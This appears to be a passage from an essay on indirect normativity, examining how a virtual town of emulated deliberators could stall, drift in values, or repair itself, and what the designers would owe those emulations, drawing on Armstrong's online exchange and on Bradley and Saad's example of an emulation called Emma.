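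Comfort could weaken the residents' wish to finish. If the town closes when the group reaches its conclusion, every resident has a reason to find one more question to study, and they could do so honestly because there will always be another question. The designers could remove this incentive by guaranteeing that residents keep their homes whatever they conclude and however long they take. But people with a secure and pleasant life might still put off finishing. Asking the group for its current answer at every review would at least give outsiders something to use if the deliberation never ended. No study of crews tests this problem, because a crew's stay ends whether or not it finishes its work.

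### Could the deliberators repair the town themselves?

The designers might not need to foresee all these problems. In Leake's plan, the people inside may spend their time designing a better environment for themselves. In another online exchange about indirect normativity, a commenter made the argument to Armstrong in more detail, suggesting that the idealised people could develop a theory of what might go wrong, seal off parts of the process, and study them from outside. Any problem that someone could fix by noticing it in the running system would then tend to disappear. The deliberators should also be able to anticipate any failure that critics can anticipate today.

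Armstrong called leaving problems to wiser versions of ourselves an almost fully general counterargument, because the same reply could be made to any difficulty. He had already found problems that others missed, and he did not trust idealised people to find them all, or to find them before altering themselves. A larger and more varied group would be more likely to notice problems, but he pointed out that it would also have more ways to fail socially.

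The commenter asked why people today should be better placed to solve these problems than their successors. Armstrong replied that we understand the pressures on us much better than those on simulated future people, and that we agree more strongly with our present values than with values they might come to hold. He concluded that we should work on the problems about values early and leave technical ones to the simulated people. Another participant took a middle position, arguing that we need to think enough beforehand to give the group a critical set of considerations from which it could work out the rest.

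The middle position seems best, but that depends on what goes into the core. Deliberators can probably repair a fault that annoys them, such as bad food or a clumsy voting rule. They are much less likely to repair one that impairs their ability to notice it. People whose enthusiasm has faded may not miss it, and people whose values have drifted may be pleased with the new ones. So the designers should settle in advance how outsiders will check for these changes, and leave the food and most of the rules to the deliberators.

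Sealing off part of the group would help only if the observers had not changed in the same way as the people they observed, which is another reason to keep copies of the members from the first day. The group would also need a rule against editing its members' minds or removing the outside checks between reviews. Otherwise, a mistaken first repair might leave the group unable to notice the mistake.

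### What the designers would owe the deliberators

The residents' health may matter for their own sake, as well as because illness could spoil their conclusions. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then tests and alters her until her goals suit its purposes. They argue that the company would probably wrong Emma in ten ways: by how it creates her, and by destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, surveilling her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities, and denying her a political voice.

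Emma never consented, so the argument applies less directly to a volunteer who chose to enter a virtual town. But Bradley and Saad's points about confinement and consent still matter. They reject the defence that freedom inside a virtual world excuses confinement, because imprisoning innocent people is wrong however much freedom they have within the prison. So making the town large wouldn't excuse the designers from providing an exit.

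Bradley and Saad also want stronger evidence of consent when a treatment mainly benefits other people, as when someone gives a kidney to a stranger. A century of work for humanity's benefit would surely be such a case. They add that consent at one time doesn't guarantee consent later if a person's psychology changes greatly. This supports asking residents for consent again at every review.

Giving emulated people a pleasant life would not excuse every wrong done to them. In an example that Bradley and Saad take from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, having once helped a colleague get a pay rise doesn't excuse stealing from her. And if the designers made a hundred copies miserable while perfecting the town, the happiness of the final residents would not compensate those copies.

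Bradley and Saad discuss appointing a welfare officer to defend an emulation's interests, which they think may be necessary but is far from sufficient. In the virtual town, this officer would need the power to pause the run without the designers' permission. Residents deciding the future of humanity would also need legal standing outside the town, because otherwise they might have no say over their own electricity supply.

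It's uncertain whether emulated people would have experiences. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to assign at least a 50 percent probability that Emma is conscious and has moral interests. They think it unreasonable, on current evidence, to assign less than a 1 percent probability that her interests are comparable to an ordinary human's. Two hundred people living for a century amount to 20,000 person-years. Even 1 percent of that is 200, and an experiment that was certain to confine human beings for 200 person-years would need a strong justification.

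These duties conflict with some of the checks that would make the deliberation more reliable. Running the group in a second town, rerunning a century for an auditor, and keeping observers from the first day would each create more people. Even a trial year would conflict with the duties unless the unsuccessful candidates had somewhere to live afterwards. If 300 emulated candidates competed for 200 places, 100 people would need a home when the trial ended. Bradley and Saad count deleting an emulation as a wrong, so the designers would have to set aside enough resources to keep those 100 people running before starting the first test.
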